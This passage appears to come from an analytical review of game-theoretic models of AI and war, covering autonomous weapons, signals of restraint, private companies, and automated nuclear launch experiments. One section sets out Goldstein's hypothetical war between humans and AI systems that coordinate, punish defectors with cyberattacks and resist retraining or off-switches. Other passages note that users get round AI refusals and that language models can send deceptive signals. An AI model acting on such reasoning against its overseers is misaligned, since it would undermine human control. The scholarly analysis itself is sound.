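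Suppose a great power values control of a neighbour at 60, has an even chance of success, and expects war to cost 35. Attacking is then worth 0.5 × 60 − 35 = −5. This value rises to 1 if the chance of success rises to 0.6, if the cost falls to 29, or if the leader gains 6 in political support. According to the dissertation, none of these effects is certain, and each would only slightly increase the incentive to attack. A slight increase matters most when a government is already close to attacking.

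There is little evidence for the political route. In a survey for the dissertation, the use of robots had no significant effect on the Russian public's support for a military intervention. Moral arguments had the most influence. The survey covered only one scenario in one country, but it gives some reason to doubt that publics will support more wars just because machines do the fighting.

The dissertation advises the United States to use new technology to improve its chances of winning and lower the cost of mobilising, rather than to lower the cost of fighting. Suppose Washington values the threatened country at 50 and has a 0.6 chance of defending it successfully, and that mobilising costs 15 and fighting costs 20. Defending the country is then worth (0.6 × 50) − (15 + 20) = −5, so a promise to defend it is not believable. If mobilising cost only 5, defence would be worth 5. Raising the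 chance of success to 0.8 would also make defence worth 5, and it would reduce the attacker's chance of winning, which lowering the cost of fighting would not do.

This advice seems to conflict with the idea that a signal has to be expensive. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, helps resolve the conflict by showing that mobilisation both sinks costs and ties hands. It ties hands because it raises the chance of winning, which makes fighting more attractive. In the example, once Washington has spent the 15, defending the country is worth 30 − 20 = 10. Cheap autonomous forces reduce the sunk costs but can still tie hands. They do not guarantee honest signals, since Slantchev also shows that states can bluff when one action has both effects.

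### Equal rivals and the value of soldiers

Autonomous weapons make less difference between states that can devastate each other. Most of the cost of such a war comes from enemy attacks on a country's cities and people, and Sterbenz and Trager foresee no defence that could stop every missile. If a nuclear war would cost a state 400 and its chance of winning is 0.5, it is resolved to fight only if it values the stakes at more than 800. Sending a drone fleet at a cost of 10 is almost no evidence that it values them that highly.

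They expect human risk to become a stronger signal as it becomes rarer. The classic case is a tripwire force, a small body of troops stationed where an attacker would have to kill them. The troops could not stop an invasion, but their deaths would push their government into the war.

Suppose a state has promised to defend an ally against a nuclear power, and fighting would leave it 20 worse off than staying out. If its own soldiers died in the first attack, public anger at staying out would leave its leader 50 worse off, so the state would fight. If the attack destroyed only drones, that anger might leave the leader only 5 worse off, and the state would abandon its ally. An attacker who understood this would be deterred less by drones than by troops, even if the drones fought better.

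Whether publics and rivals reason this way is an empirical question. Gartzke (2019), in *Blood and robots*, asks whether the logic of war will still require human sacrifice when machines could replace people at the front. One RAND wargame suggested that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, argue that troops on the ground can show a commitment to the rules of war and that relying on them means an aggressor must risk its own people's lives. On this view, that risk is useful because it restrains the attacker, rather than because it commits the defender, as with a tripwire.

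Machines can tie hands too, if a government programs them to retaliate without further orders. An automated launch system would be the extreme case.

### Speed and ambiguous movements

The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* (2025) examines how AI may change militarised bargaining, in which states use or threaten force to get their way in disputes. It concludes that autonomous weapons make threats more credible because a state can project power precisely and cheaply without a large mobilisation. It also warns that fewer military deaths could lower the political and moral barriers to war. Sterbenz and Trager's distinction suggests that both effects will be strongest against weak opponents, since a cheap first strike on a nuclear power could still lead to a ruinous war.

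Speed is also dangerous between equals. Autonomous weapons can cut the time between detecting a target and firing from minutes to seconds, and an AI system with incomplete or misleading data may recommend a premature response. Brinkmanship relies on giving the other side time to notice a rising risk and back down. If two automated forces react to each other within seconds, neither government may have that time. Sterbenz and Trager compare this to the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms caused an extreme swing in American share prices. They add that machines do not panic as people do in a crisis, so the overall effect could be to raise or lower the risk of war.

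The Belfer Center group also points out that assigning responsibility for what an autonomous system does can be hard, which affects signalling as well as law. When a crewed ship enters disputed waters, the other side can usually assume that someone chose to send it there. An autonomous vessel may be there because it was ordered to go, because it misread its sensors or because a hacker fed it false data. A government could exploit this doubt by calling a deliberate move a malfunction, but its real warnings would then be easier to dismiss.

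### Signalling restraint when the aggressor has more to gain

To avoid a preventive attack, a state that is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage must persuade its rival that it would not use its power to threaten the rival's survival. Patell and Guest adapt Fearon's 1997 signalling game to this problem by replacing the state that wants to seem willing to fight with one that wants to seem willing to hold back.

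State A knows whether its leader is restrained or aggressive, but State B does not. A first sends a signal, and B then decides whether to attack. If B waits, A gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to use it. Only an aggressive leader gains from dominating B.

Suppose an aggressive leader would gain 100 from dominating B, B would lose 150, and each side would lose 30 in a preventive war. B should attack if it thinks the chance of domination is above 30/150, or 20 percent. A now makes a public promise and would lose 20 by breaking it. An aggressive leader would still gain 80 by breaking the promise, so it plans to break it, but it makes the promise because B might otherwise attack. A leader who isn't aggressive makes the same promise, so B learns nothing from it. If B put the chance that the leader was aggressive at 40 percent before the promise, it still does, so it attacks.

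If the penalty for breaking the promise were 100 or more, an aggressive leader would have no reason to break it, so B would no longer need to know which kind of leader it faced. Patell and Guest show that in their basic game a promise can keep the peace only by changing what an aggressor would do later, not by revealing whether a leader is an aggressor.

The one exception is that an aggressive leader might be so afraid of losing its lead that it would rather fight now than hold an advantage it could not use. With these numbers, that leader would refuse to make the promise if the penalty for breaking it were at least 130 and if leaving the advantage unused felt at least as bad as a war. B would then know that the leader was aggressive, and would attack.

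Sinking costs cannot signal restraint here, because an aggressive leader would pay any sum that a restrained one would. In Fearon's original game, a resolved state can outspend a bluffer because it cares more about the prize. Here, a restrained leader would pay at most 30 to prevent a war, which is what the war would cost it. An aggressive leader would pay up to 130, because avoiding the war also gives it the chance to dominate. The table applies this reasoning to all four mechanisms that Quek identified.

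| Signal of restraint | When A pays | Effect on an aggressive leader who would gain 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Only if it breaks its promise | Restrains the leader if the penalty is at least 100 |
| Sunk costs | Now, whatever it does later | None at any price |
| Installment costs | Later, whatever it does | None at any price |
| Reducible costs | Now, with repayment if it keeps its promise | Restrains the leader if the deposit is at least 100 |

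Quek's favourable result for low reducible costs does not hold in this game, because an aggressor can gain time by paying a small deposit.

### Why today's penalties may not bind later

Patell and Guest identify two obstacles that advanced AI makes much worse. The first, which they call the power-shift problem, is that a signal must influence what the United States would do after AI has made it far stronger, when penalties that look severe today might seem trivial. Suppose Washington deposits assets worth 100 with a third party, and AI then makes the American economy ten times larger. If the deposit then matters only a tenth as much, it restrains the government no more than a penalty of 10 would today.

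Public promises have the same problem. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign rival, especially if breaking it seems to benefit them, and a dominant state could ignore penalties from other governments. Patell and Guest think concern for reputation would still provide some restraint, because a government might prefer to grow rich and admired without ruling as a tyrant, but they doubt this would be enough by itself.

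The size of the problem depends on what a decisive advantage would really be worth. If Fearon is right about nuclear deterrence, and the risk of retaliation reduced that value from 100 to 15, a penalty of 20 for breaking a promise would restrain even an aggressive leader. Promises of restraint are therefore most believable where the danger is smallest. They could still help if B overestimated what AI could do but knew that American leaders did not overestimate it.

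The type-shift problem is that a state's intentions can change. In signalling models, a state's "type" is the hidden characteristic that others want to discover, which here is how much it wants to dominate. Standard models treat the type as fixed, but governments change after elections, and leaders may become more ambitious when they have the chance to dominate. No official has held that much power, so a rival may assume the worst about their intentions.

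In the example, even if B is certain that A's present leader is restrained, B should still attack if it thinks there is more than a 20 percent chance that A will have become aggressive by the time A gains its advantage. If the chance of that change is 5 percent a year, the cumulative chance passes 20 percent in the fifth year. A rival could therefore be harder to reassure if the United States takes a long time to gain a decisive advantage.

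Patell and Guest argue that changing intentions threaten even promises that would work if intentions stayed the same. That is true only if the new leader would gain more from breaking the promise than the penalty takes away. If the penalty were 100, the promise would also bind a leader who became aggressive later, as long as that leader valued domination at no more than 100. A large enough penalty would therefore work whether or not intentions changed, but nobody can be sure in advance how large it must be.

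An American promise may also need to reassure B for only a few years, if B expects to catch up in AI by then.

### Removing the option to dominate

A government could avoid the question of penalties by making itself unable to dominate other countries. Patell and Guest call such measures foreclosure guarantees. The United States might ensure that its AI systems lacked the abilities needed for a decisive advantage, such as the ability to design radically new weapons. Or it might build systems that had these abilities but would refuse to use them to threaten another country's survival, whoever gave the order. If a rival could be certain that the guarantee would hold, the government's intentions would no longer matter.

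The technical obstacles are severe. Developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse reliably, and users often get around the restrictions. Removing dangerous abilities is also difficult, because they may emerge as a system becomes generally more capable. An AI that refused to design a weapon might still make a scientific discovery that human engineers could turn into one. To prevent this, a government might have to give up much of the research that makes advanced AI valuable.

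To check the guarantee, a rival would also need to know that the systems it had seen were safe, that nobody had retrained them to remove the restriction, and that the United States had no secret systems elsewhere. Ruling out secret systems could require monitoring large amounts of computing power throughout the country, which is the kind of intrusion that makes inspections unattractive.

Even a perfect guarantee for one system might not cover the next. AI already helps to develop new AI, so for the guarantee to last, each system would have to refuse to work on a successor that lacked the same restriction. Such a rule could be dangerous, because safety researchers want people to be able to correct an AI system's goals, and a restriction passed on to every generation would deliberately prevent this. Someone could also use the technique to lock in a mistaken or malicious principle.

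### What a government could do now

Most of Patell and Guest's near-term recommendations are more modest. American officials could hold regular talks with rivals about how they intend to use AI. Statements prove little because they are easy to make, but rivals might at least learn from repeated meetings whether American aims were changing. The government could also appoint people with a record of restraint.

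Developers could broaden Delaney's proposed rule by writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that set out how an AI system should behave. Patell and Guest think this would send a useful signal even if Americans could get round the requirement fairly easily, especially if public procedures made it harder to remove. Special hardware might one day enforce limits on what an AI system could do, though its designers think it could take several years to develop.

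Congress could make a surprise attack harder to order. Presidents have often started limited military operations without its approval, and some covert operations can remain hidden from most of its members indefinitely. A law requiring consultation before a first strike would make it more politically damaging for a president to break a promise not to strike first. Whether the law covered attacks by autonomous systems would depend on its wording. One bill from 2014 covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or were likely to last, more than a week. An autonomous attack might involve no soldiers and end within hours, so it could fall outside such a law as well as spare the attacker casualties.

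In the two-leader example, small measures like these achieve nothing. They look more useful if leaders differ in how much they would gain from domination. Suppose B thinks there is a 50 percent chance that A's leader is restrained, a 15 percent chance that the leader values domination at 15, and a 35 percent chance that the leader values it at 100. B also thinks A has only an even chance of gaining a decisive advantage. Without a promise, the chance of domination is 0.5 × 50 = 25 percent, which is above B's threshold of 20 percent, so B attacks. If A's leader makes a promise and would lose 20 by breaking it, a leader who values domination at 15 will keep it. The chance of domination then falls to 0.5 × 35 = 17.5 percent, so B waits.

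This supports Patell and Guest's view that several weak measures together could prevent a war if the rival is uncertain about American power and intentions. It gives little reason to think they could do so if the rival is convinced that the United States will become dominant and wants to use its advantage.

For that harder case, they discuss three speculative mechanisms:

- In an escrow arrangement, the United States would place valuable assets under someone else's control and lose them if it attacked. It might house many of its AI chips abroad and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them. But an aggressive government might capture the chips during its attack.
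- Active shields are weapons that can fire only in response to aggression. They would have to make up most of the arsenal, and neither side could be able to fool them about who had attacked first. A simpler limit on where a weapon can operate would be easier to verify.
- Automatic degradation would disable important American assets, such as the power supply of military data centres, if sensors detected an American first strike. A false alarm, or a rival's forged evidence, could cripple the country by mistake.

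Patell and Guest acknowledge that the United States is very unlikely to agree to any of these today. All three also require it to trust a foreign host or a machine with part of its defence, which it may find harder to accept than the risk they are meant to reduce.

### Signals that are noisy or contradict each other

Signalling games usually assume that the other side notices a signal and understands it as the sender intended. *Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, 2023), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examines how far this holds for AI. It applies Quek's four costly-signalling mechanisms to current policy. A government can tie its hands by publicly committing to test its models, sink costs in testing facilities, accept installment costs by accounting for the chips in data centres, or incur reducible costs by investing in more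 interpretable AI.

Patell and Guest's reasoning implies that the second and third of these could not prove that a future dominant power would restrain itself. CSET is mainly concerned with the smaller problem of misunderstandings over AI that states and companies are already deploying. The gains from deceiving a rival are much lower in that case, so signals with ordinary costs may be informative.

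Some signals are accidental. The American campaign for "democratic AI", meaning AI that respects privacy and civil liberties, shows other countries what Washington values, but it can also alienate partners who do not share those values and expose the United States to charges of hypocrisy. Companies also send signals when they release or withhold a model. They may be thinking about customers and competitors, but foreign governments may mistake their decisions for government signals. Patell and Guest cite research on Chinese military analysts who treated AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from Google's DeepMind, as evidence of American state power.

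Suppose B thinks there is an even chance that A is restrained. A restrained government would issue a reassuring policy 80 percent of the time, and an aggressive government would issue the same policy 60 percent. Seeing the policy raises B's estimate to 57 percent. Then a leading American company announces a new military system. B would expect such an announcement 40 percent of the time under a restrained government and 60 percent under an aggressive one. If the two signals are otherwise independent, B's estimate falls to 47 percent, slightly below where it started.

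CSET therefore advises governments to consider whether, how and through which channels to reveal a capability. Matching statements from officials and companies can reinforce each other, but openness can conflict with privacy and security. CSET also recommends rehearsing signals in exercises with allies and competitors to learn how others would read them. If governments let AI help write or interpret their messages, these exercises would need to include the AI systems, because language models playing national leaders can send deceptive signals of their own.

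Even with better coordination, some of a state's signals will contradict each other, because it often has to threaten and reassure the same rival. A large autonomous force near Taiwan might show that the United States would defend the island, but it could also look like preparation for a first strike. Reassurance can also cause alarm. If Washington declared that it would use secret AI-designed weapons only in response to aggression, Beijing might conclude that such weapons were close to completion. Patell and Guest think the benefit of the declaration would probably outweigh this risk, since it would be only weak evidence that a decisive advantage was near.

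## Where the assumption of a single rational state breaks down

A government's signals are hard to read even when it sends them all itself, and with AI, many of the signals come from companies. The models described so far treat each state as a single player that knows what it wants, can estimate its chances and understands its rival well enough to bargain. Theorists know this is a simplification. It matters only where a more realistic account would change the models' conclusions, as it sometimes would for AI.

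### Companies between governments

Private developers lead much of the most advanced work, and Kreps points out, in a collection she wrote with colleagues, that their timetables and incentives can differ from their government's. She thinks this weakens signalling and could let a company's misstep grow into a crisis. Companies also race each other within a country, so they may press ahead even when their government has decided to hold back. Brundage notes in the same collection that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind each said in their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if others did.

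Suppose two governments sincerely agree to limit AI development, and each has five leading companies. If each company has an independent 5 percent chance of breaking the limits in a given year, the chance that at least one of the ten breaks them is 40 percent. If the first breach ends the agreement, it will probably collapse within two years, although neither government chose to break it. Inspections and penalties that cut each company's chance to 1 percent would lower the yearly risk of a breach to about 10 percent.

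A company might also start a fight. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which a robotics company shoots down foreign spy drones over its premises and then, without permission, attacks drone facilities abroad. Its government sends in the police, and the company responds with a covert cyberattack on that government, partly to make it more willing to fight the foreign state. The story is invented and rather lurid, but the company's attack abroad illustrates a real difficulty for deterrence, because the foreign state would have to decide very quickly whether a government had attacked it.

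Patell and Guest defend treating the state as the actor anyway. Governments can buy what companies build, as they already do with most weapons. In 2025 the Pentagon announced AI awards to four American developers with a ceiling of $200 million. The government may also become more involved with these companies as AI grows more powerful. If rivals believe the government and the companies are closely linked, they will act on that belief whether or not it is true.

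The assumption of a single rational state looks easier to defend for China. According to the Jamestown Foundation (2025), an American research institute, the pursuit of AGI is a top priority in the Communist Party's increasingly centralised technology planning. The Chinese military also seems able to obtain AI from privately owned companies. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* found that nearly three-quarters of the 338 suppliers it examined of AI-related goods and services to the military reported no state ownership. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* likewise found private firms ahead of state-owned ones in supplying the military with tools based on DeepSeek's models.

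All this evidence is about whether a state can obtain what its companies make. Stopping those companies from making something is harder, because it takes laws, inspectors and a willingness to lose business. The single-player assumption is therefore safer in models of threats than in models of mutual restraint.

### How rivals read each other's companies

Chinese military analysts treated AlphaGo as evidence of American state power, although DeepMind had built it to play a board game. Xiao reports this in *Three Papers on the International Political Economy of AI*, a 2025 dissertation that measures AlphaGo's effect using more than 11,000 military publications. Xiao compared the actual number of military AI publications with an estimate, based on comparable cases, of what it would have been without AlphaGo, and found that the release led to a significant increase. Publications are only a rough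 measure of what a government believes, but the analysts clearly overestimated the state's role in AlphaGo.

Americans make the same inference about China. *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (Kot, 2025) traces American export controls since the 1990s. For most of that time, Washington allowed sales for civilian use and blocked those that would directly help the Chinese military. As Chinese companies became more subordinate to the state, and civilian industry more entangled with the military, American officials found the distinction harder to apply. They eventually restricted exports of advanced chips to the whole country. *Red Lines* (2026), an American report on Chinese AI, goes further and describes the Communist Party as having collapsed the boundaries between state, military and private sector.

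Kot warns against generalising from one case, and the same controls can also be explained while treating the state as a single actor. In a second part of the dissertation, Xiao models governments that impose sanctions when they are about to lose their leverage. On this account, Washington restricted chips because China was getting closer to making its own. This explanation is compatible with the first, because it concerns the timing of the controls and the first concerns their breadth.

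The political scientist Robert Jervis would have expected both governments to see companies this way. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), he argued that leaders tend to see other states as more centralised and coordinated than they are, and so mistake accidents and internal quarrels for plans. He also argued that they interpret new evidence to fit what they already believe.

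In the bargaining model, the effect of overestimating a rival depends on whether the mistake is about its present or future strength. If B overestimates A's present strength, it offers A more than it needs to, and peace holds. But if company announcements lead B to overestimate A's future strength, B could start a preventive war over a shift in power that will never come. The model can take a false belief as an input, but predicting which false beliefs are likely requires something like Jervis's psychology.

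### Two ideas of deterrence

Zatsepina (2026), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, doubts that nuclear powers all reason in the way Kenneth Waltz's argument about nuclear weapons requires. Waltz, one of the best-known theorists of international relations, argued that these weapons make major war extremely unlikely because even a crude calculation shows what each side could do to the other.

Western deterrence centres on threatening a response. The Russian term, *strategicheskoe sderzhivanie*, is closer to "strategic restraining". It covers active steps, in peacetime and in war, to hold an opponent back with a combination of nuclear forces, conventional weapons and information campaigns. Russia also deliberately keeps opponents unsure about the scale, time and place of any retaliation. Western analysts often assume that Russian planners think as they do. Some have argued, for example, that Russia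 wants smaller nuclear weapons to exploit a gap in the American arsenal. Specialists cited by Zatsepina find no such reasoning in Russian doctrine, which relies instead on the United States having limited interests in a distant regional war.

AI could build this kind of error into a warning system. Suppose a system estimates a 2 percent chance that Russia is about to attack, and then detects Russian missile forces moving. Russia would make this move 90 percent of the time if it planned to attack. If the designers assume that it would make the move only 5 percent of the time without such a plan, the system's estimate jumps to 27 percent. If the true figure is 30 percent, because Russia also moves its forces to deter opponents, the right estimate is 6 percent. The sensors and arithmetic are correct in both cases. Zatsepina is mainly concerned with this sort of inadvertent escalation, in which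 the equipment works as intended but gives a wrong picture of the other side's intentions. Much of the record of past nuclear close calls also remains secret, so a system trained on public records would have gaps that its users might not notice.

Zatsepina also considers the opposing case, that AI might detect threats more reliably, give leaders practice in simulated crises and help them understand an adversary's red lines. Zatsepina replies that these benefits depend on transparent algorithms, agreed protocols and mutual trust, which rarely exist. That seems too pessimistic about at least one of the benefits, because American designers in the example could correct the 5 percent figure by studying Russian doctrine, without Moscow's help.

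Waltz's central point also holds. An American president who misunderstands Russian doctrine still knows that Russia can destroy American cities, and Zatsepina acknowledges that even the war in Ukraine has not led to a nuclear exchange. The article studies ideas and does not assess how far Russia has integrated AI into its nuclear command. It gives good reason to worry about how a crisis might escalate, but much less reason to think that either side would choose a nuclear war.

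### Odds that nobody can measure

Kreps observes that AI has no equivalent of a missile count. Computing power is the closest measure, because each chip can do only a limited number of calculations per second and few companies make the best chips. Brundage suggests that inspectors might eventually account for how a country uses most of its computing power, reducing the unexplained remainder, or "dark compute", to an acceptable level. But a company can run a data centre in another country, and counting chips doesn't measure improvements in algorithms.

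Testing the AI itself does not solve the problem. Goldstein points out that there is no obvious way to convert a test score into a probability of winning a conflict.

Bargaining does not require accurate odds. In the original example, the prize is worth 100 and fighting would cost each side 10. A demands at least 100 times its own estimate of its chance of winning, minus 10. B concedes at most 100 times its estimate of A's chance, plus 10. A deal exists unless A's estimate exceeds B's by more than 20 percentage points, which is the sum of the two costs as a share of the prize.

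The table shows how often the range would disappear if each government's estimate contained an independent random error. The errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 or 20 points.

| Cost of war to each side | Largest gap that allows a deal | No deal, with errors of 10 points | No deal, with errors of 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 points | 39% | 44% |
| 10 | 20 points | 8% | 24% |
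| 40 | 80 points | Almost never | 0.2% |

Poor measurement is therefore a minor danger when both sides expect a ruinous war, but a serious danger when they expect the war to do little damage, perhaps because they would fight it with drones or cyberattacks. The figures would be lower if governments revised their estimates when a rival proved stubborn, but Fearon found little evidence that they do.

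Kreps hopes that AI simulations of crises will eventually narrow the gap, if governments and companies agree on common assumptions and testing methods so that their forecasts converge. She accepts that the systems could share the same flaws. When states bargain over the present balance of power, a shared error is much safer than a disagreement. If both sides wrongly put A's chance of winning at 80 percent, they can still settle on any share for A between 70 and 90 percent. But if both sides exaggerate how much stronger A will become, that could lead B to attack.

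### Goldstein's model of a war between humans and AI

So far AI has been something that states or companies own. Goldstein instead treats AI systems as a party to the conflict, and assumes that their goals clash with people's, that they can anticipate what others will do, and that they are about as capable as humans. Much weaker systems would pose little threat, and much stronger ones would have practically no reason to bargain with people.

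The model is Fearon's, except that the loss from war is the fraction of the disputed resources that the fighting destroys. If the resources are worth 1, each side has an even chance of winning, and fighting destroys a fifth of the resources, then each side expects 0.4 from fighting, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than 0.4. As with states, conflicting goals are not enough to cause a war. A comment on *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* makes the same point.

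Goldstein agrees, but expects the conditions for a deal to be missing. The first condition is that the two sides roughly agree about who would win. This would be difficult because people and AI systems have never fought a war, the fighting might take place largely on computer networks, and AI systems can behave unexpectedly outside the settings in which developers tested them. Optimists could reply that both sides would be equally uncertain. Goldstein answers that people and AI systems may analyse the same evidence quite differently, and that many people will assume AI can never be more than a docile tool. If war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, no deal exists once the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 125 percent. For example, if people are certain of victory, no deal exists if the AI systems put their own chances above 25 percent.

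The second condition is that the bargain will last. AI systems improve as developers add data and computing power, sometimes gain abilities suddenly, and may come to improve themselves. People could then foresee that any deal would get worse for them. Both the size and the speed of the change matter. Goldstein cites later work by Fearon suggesting that rational parties can often adjust peacefully to a gradual shift, and Powell's condition for very patient states also implies this. If war destroys 20 percent of what the states are fighting over, a declining side should attack when it expects its chance of winning to fall by more than 25 points in one step. A single drop from 80 percent to zero would lead to war, but four drops of 20 points each would not.

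Some compromises would themselves shift power. Letting AI systems improve themselves a little would make them slightly stronger in the next dispute, and an off-switch would weaken them in all later disputes.

Once a war began, it might also be hard to limit. Enemies often restrain themselves at what Schelling called focal points, which are obvious stopping places, such as a coastline or the line between conventional and nuclear weapons, that each side expects the other to respect. In Goldstein's example, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. A side that fights without limits against a restrained enemy gets 0.3 and leaves the enemy with nothing. This is a Stag Hunt, and each side should hold back only if it is more than 50 percent sure that the other will. Human enemies can spare each other's civilians because both have civilians to lose, but AI systems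 might have no civilians or territory, and their data centres may stand inside human cities.

### How far AI systems resemble states

AI systems have no government, but Goldstein argues that they could still vote online, pool money digitally and punish defectors with cyberattacks, and that they might start small, with a strike against the companies that use them. They would not need a state to fight a war, since most modern wars are civil wars.

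Collective action is possible, but the sides would not necessarily be humans and AI. Thousands of copies of one system might coordinate better than any government's departments do, while systems from competing companies may have little in common. Humanity is even less united. A state that was losing to its rival would be tempted to ally with AI systems rather than fight them. Goldstein suggests giving AI systems a national identity so that they feel attached to existing states. That might prevent a war between humans and AI by making the systems more dependable soldiers for states that fight each other.

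People can also copy an AI system, test it thousands of times, look inside it and retrain it, none of which a state can do to another state. If interpretability research succeeds, people might know far more about an AI opponent than the US government knows about the Chinese government. But these same powers make human promises hard to believe, because an AI system that accepted a deal would have to trust people not to alter it afterwards.

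Another difference is that states bargain over changes to what they already hold, while today's AI systems own nothing. In Goldstein's model, a side with nothing prefers war if it has any chance of winning. But suppose people would delete the AI systems after defeating them, which would leave the systems 0.3 worse off than they are now. If the contested resources are worth 1, war would destroy a fifth of them, and the AI systems have a 20 percent chance of winning, then war is worth (0.2 × 0.8) − (0.8 × 0.3) = −0.08 to them, so they would keep the peace. Goldstein would rather give them something to lose, such as property, the right to make contracts, or even their own territory. This would make peace more valuable to them, but it would also give them resources to fight with.

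Goldstein's most direct remedy for the commitment problem is to cap improvements in AI. A country that did this alone would fall behind its rivals, so the remedy depends on an agreement between states, which the race models show is hard to reach. The argument about shifting power seems the strongest part of the analogy, because it needs only two sides and a fast change in their strength. The argument about focal points depends much more on guesses about what AI systems will be like.

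### What a richer model can absorb

Goldstein assumes that both sides act rationally and leaves out interest groups within states. Game theorists can often add domestic politics while keeping the players rational, for example by treating a state's leader as the player instead of the state. Suppose A's leader expects a war to bring a personal political gain of 25, perhaps by distracting voters from lost jobs. In the original example, A would then demand at least 75, more than the 70 that B is willing to concede. The bargaining range disappears whenever the leader's private gain is larger than the two sides' combined costs of war.

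Rational-choice models can also include agents who disobey their principals, such as companies, officers or AI agents that act without orders. In the earlier example of ten companies, suppose that governments cannot tell a company's breach from deliberate cheating by a government, and that they suspend the agreement for a while after each breach. Whether an agreement is possible can then depend on how well governments control their companies. In the riskless race game, a government that cheats gains 4 for a year and loses 2 for each year of suspension. With these payoffs, if companies breach the agreement in 10 percent of years, a three-year suspension is enough to deter patient governments from cheating. If they breach it in 40 percent of years, no suspension is long enough, because the agreement would break down so often anyway that a government loses little by cheating.

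Rational-choice models can handle uncertainty as long as someone can list the possibilities and give them rough odds. Patell and Guest do this even for intentions that change with power. But nobody can assign odds to a weapon that no one has thought of. If analysts respond by assuming that AI could do anything, they end up playing what Fearon complained of as Calvinball, a game whose rules are made up as it goes along.

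The models also work poorly when governments disagree about what their moves mean. A theorist can write down a game in which Americans see a Russian alert as preparation for an attack and Russians see it as ordinary restraint. But the theorist must first learn of the misunderstanding by studying doctrine and psychology, and the two governments are by definition unaware of it.

Advanced AI may make it hard to tell what counts as a single player. A state's leaders change, but its territory, debts and treaties remain, so other states know whom to hold to a promise. A developer can copy an AI system, merge it with another or retrain it overnight. If one version makes a promise and a retrained version breaks it, it is unclear whether the same player has cheated, or whether punishing the new version would deter the next. Adding more players to the model does not solve this problem without a way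 to count them.

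## Survey and laboratory experiments on commitment and automated threats

*Rationalist Experiments on War* (Quek 2015) tests in a laboratory whether people behave as the simple bargaining model predicts. History is a poor test of the model because governments hide what they know about their own strength, shifts in power usually coincide with many other changes, and nobody can rerun a crisis without the shift.

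### A laboratory test of the commitment problem

Participants played a crisis bargaining game based on Fearon's 1995 explanations for war. The design isolated two mechanisms, a commitment problem and private information, so Quek could measure how each affected the risk of conflict. According to the supplement to *Rationalist Experiments on War*, the purpose was to test whether real decisions converge on the models' predictions.

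The commitment problem made conflict much more frequent, as Fearon's and Powell's reasoning implies. A different result would not have been surprising, because the model of preventive war assumes foresight and distrust, and a player might fail to look ahead or might trust the rival to be fair.

Private information made no significant difference when power was shifting, though it might still matter between states whose balance of power is stable. It may also have had little room to increase fighting. If a coming shift already led 80 percent of pairs to fight, for example, secrecy could push only the other 20 percent into fighting. Still, the finding fits Powell's view that better information does not solve a commitment problem.

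A laboratory game has clearer rules and far smaller stakes than a real crisis. Quek checked whether the result was realistic by studying Japan's decisions on the eve of the Pacific War, a case Mueller also uses. One case can show that a government has reasoned this way, but not how often governments do.

### How a machine could tie a leader's hands

Preventive war happens because a state cannot commit itself to future restraint. States making nuclear threats also face a commitment problem, because they cannot easily commit themselves to a suicidal act. In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue that an automated launch system could solve the second problem, and that an aggressor might therefore want one.

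Suppose Russian troops have seized Estonia, and Moscow threatens to use a nuclear weapon if NATO intervenes. Moscow values keeping Estonia at 100 and would lose 1,000 in a nuclear exchange. If NATO intervenes anyway, a president who still controls the weapons would rather lose Estonia than launch, and NATO can work this out. A computer programmed to launch if NATO intervenes would not compare these losses unless someone had programmed it to do that too. Switching it on is like throwing the steering wheel out of the car in full view of the other driver in a game of Chicken.

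Leaders can make nuclear threats more believable by giving officers authority to launch, putting missiles on high alert or staking their reputations in public, but in each case a person must still choose to fire. Schwartz and Horowitz examine the exception that Pauly and McDermott left open, a doomsday machine that fires without a human decision.

In principle, an automated threat can deter the other side even if it only slightly suspects that the machine exists. Suppose a NATO member values defending Estonia at 50 and would lose 1,000 in a nuclear attack, so it will intervene if it puts the chance of an attack below 5 percent. It thinks there is a 2 percent chance that a human leader would launch, so it plans to intervene. Then Moscow announces that it has switched on a machine that can launch automatically. If the member thinks there is a 10 percent chance that this is true, and a 90 percent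 chance that a real machine would fire, its estimate of the chance of an attack rises to about 11 percent and it stays out.

The Soviet Union built something close to such a machine during the Cold War, known as Dead Hand or Perimeter. Once activated, it monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and could no longer communicate with the leadership, it was designed to presume the leaders dead and pass the authority to launch to a lower-level official in a protected bunker. The system may still be active in some form.

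Dead Hand was only partly automated, because the official in the bunker still had to act. It was also defensive, since it guaranteed retaliation even if an American first strike killed the Soviet leadership (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*). Some American writers want a similar system for the United States. A machine that protected a conquest would be much more ambitious, because it would fire first, at countries that had not used nuclear weapons.

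### The Estonia experiments

No state has used an automated launch system for coercion, so Schwartz and Horowitz tested their theory with survey experiments in Britain. In their scenario, set in 2030, the war in Ukraine is over, Vladimir Putin still leads Russia, and Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member that Britain has promised to defend. Putin publicly threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia.

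Respondents read one of two versions of this threat. In the human-controlled version, Putin would make the final decision, and British and American intelligence agencies confirm that he has given the order to his military. In the automated version, Russian AI systems would launch a weapon if early-warning systems detected NATO missiles or aircraft, and a computer would make the final decision. The agencies again confirm the order, as well as the fact that the system is on.

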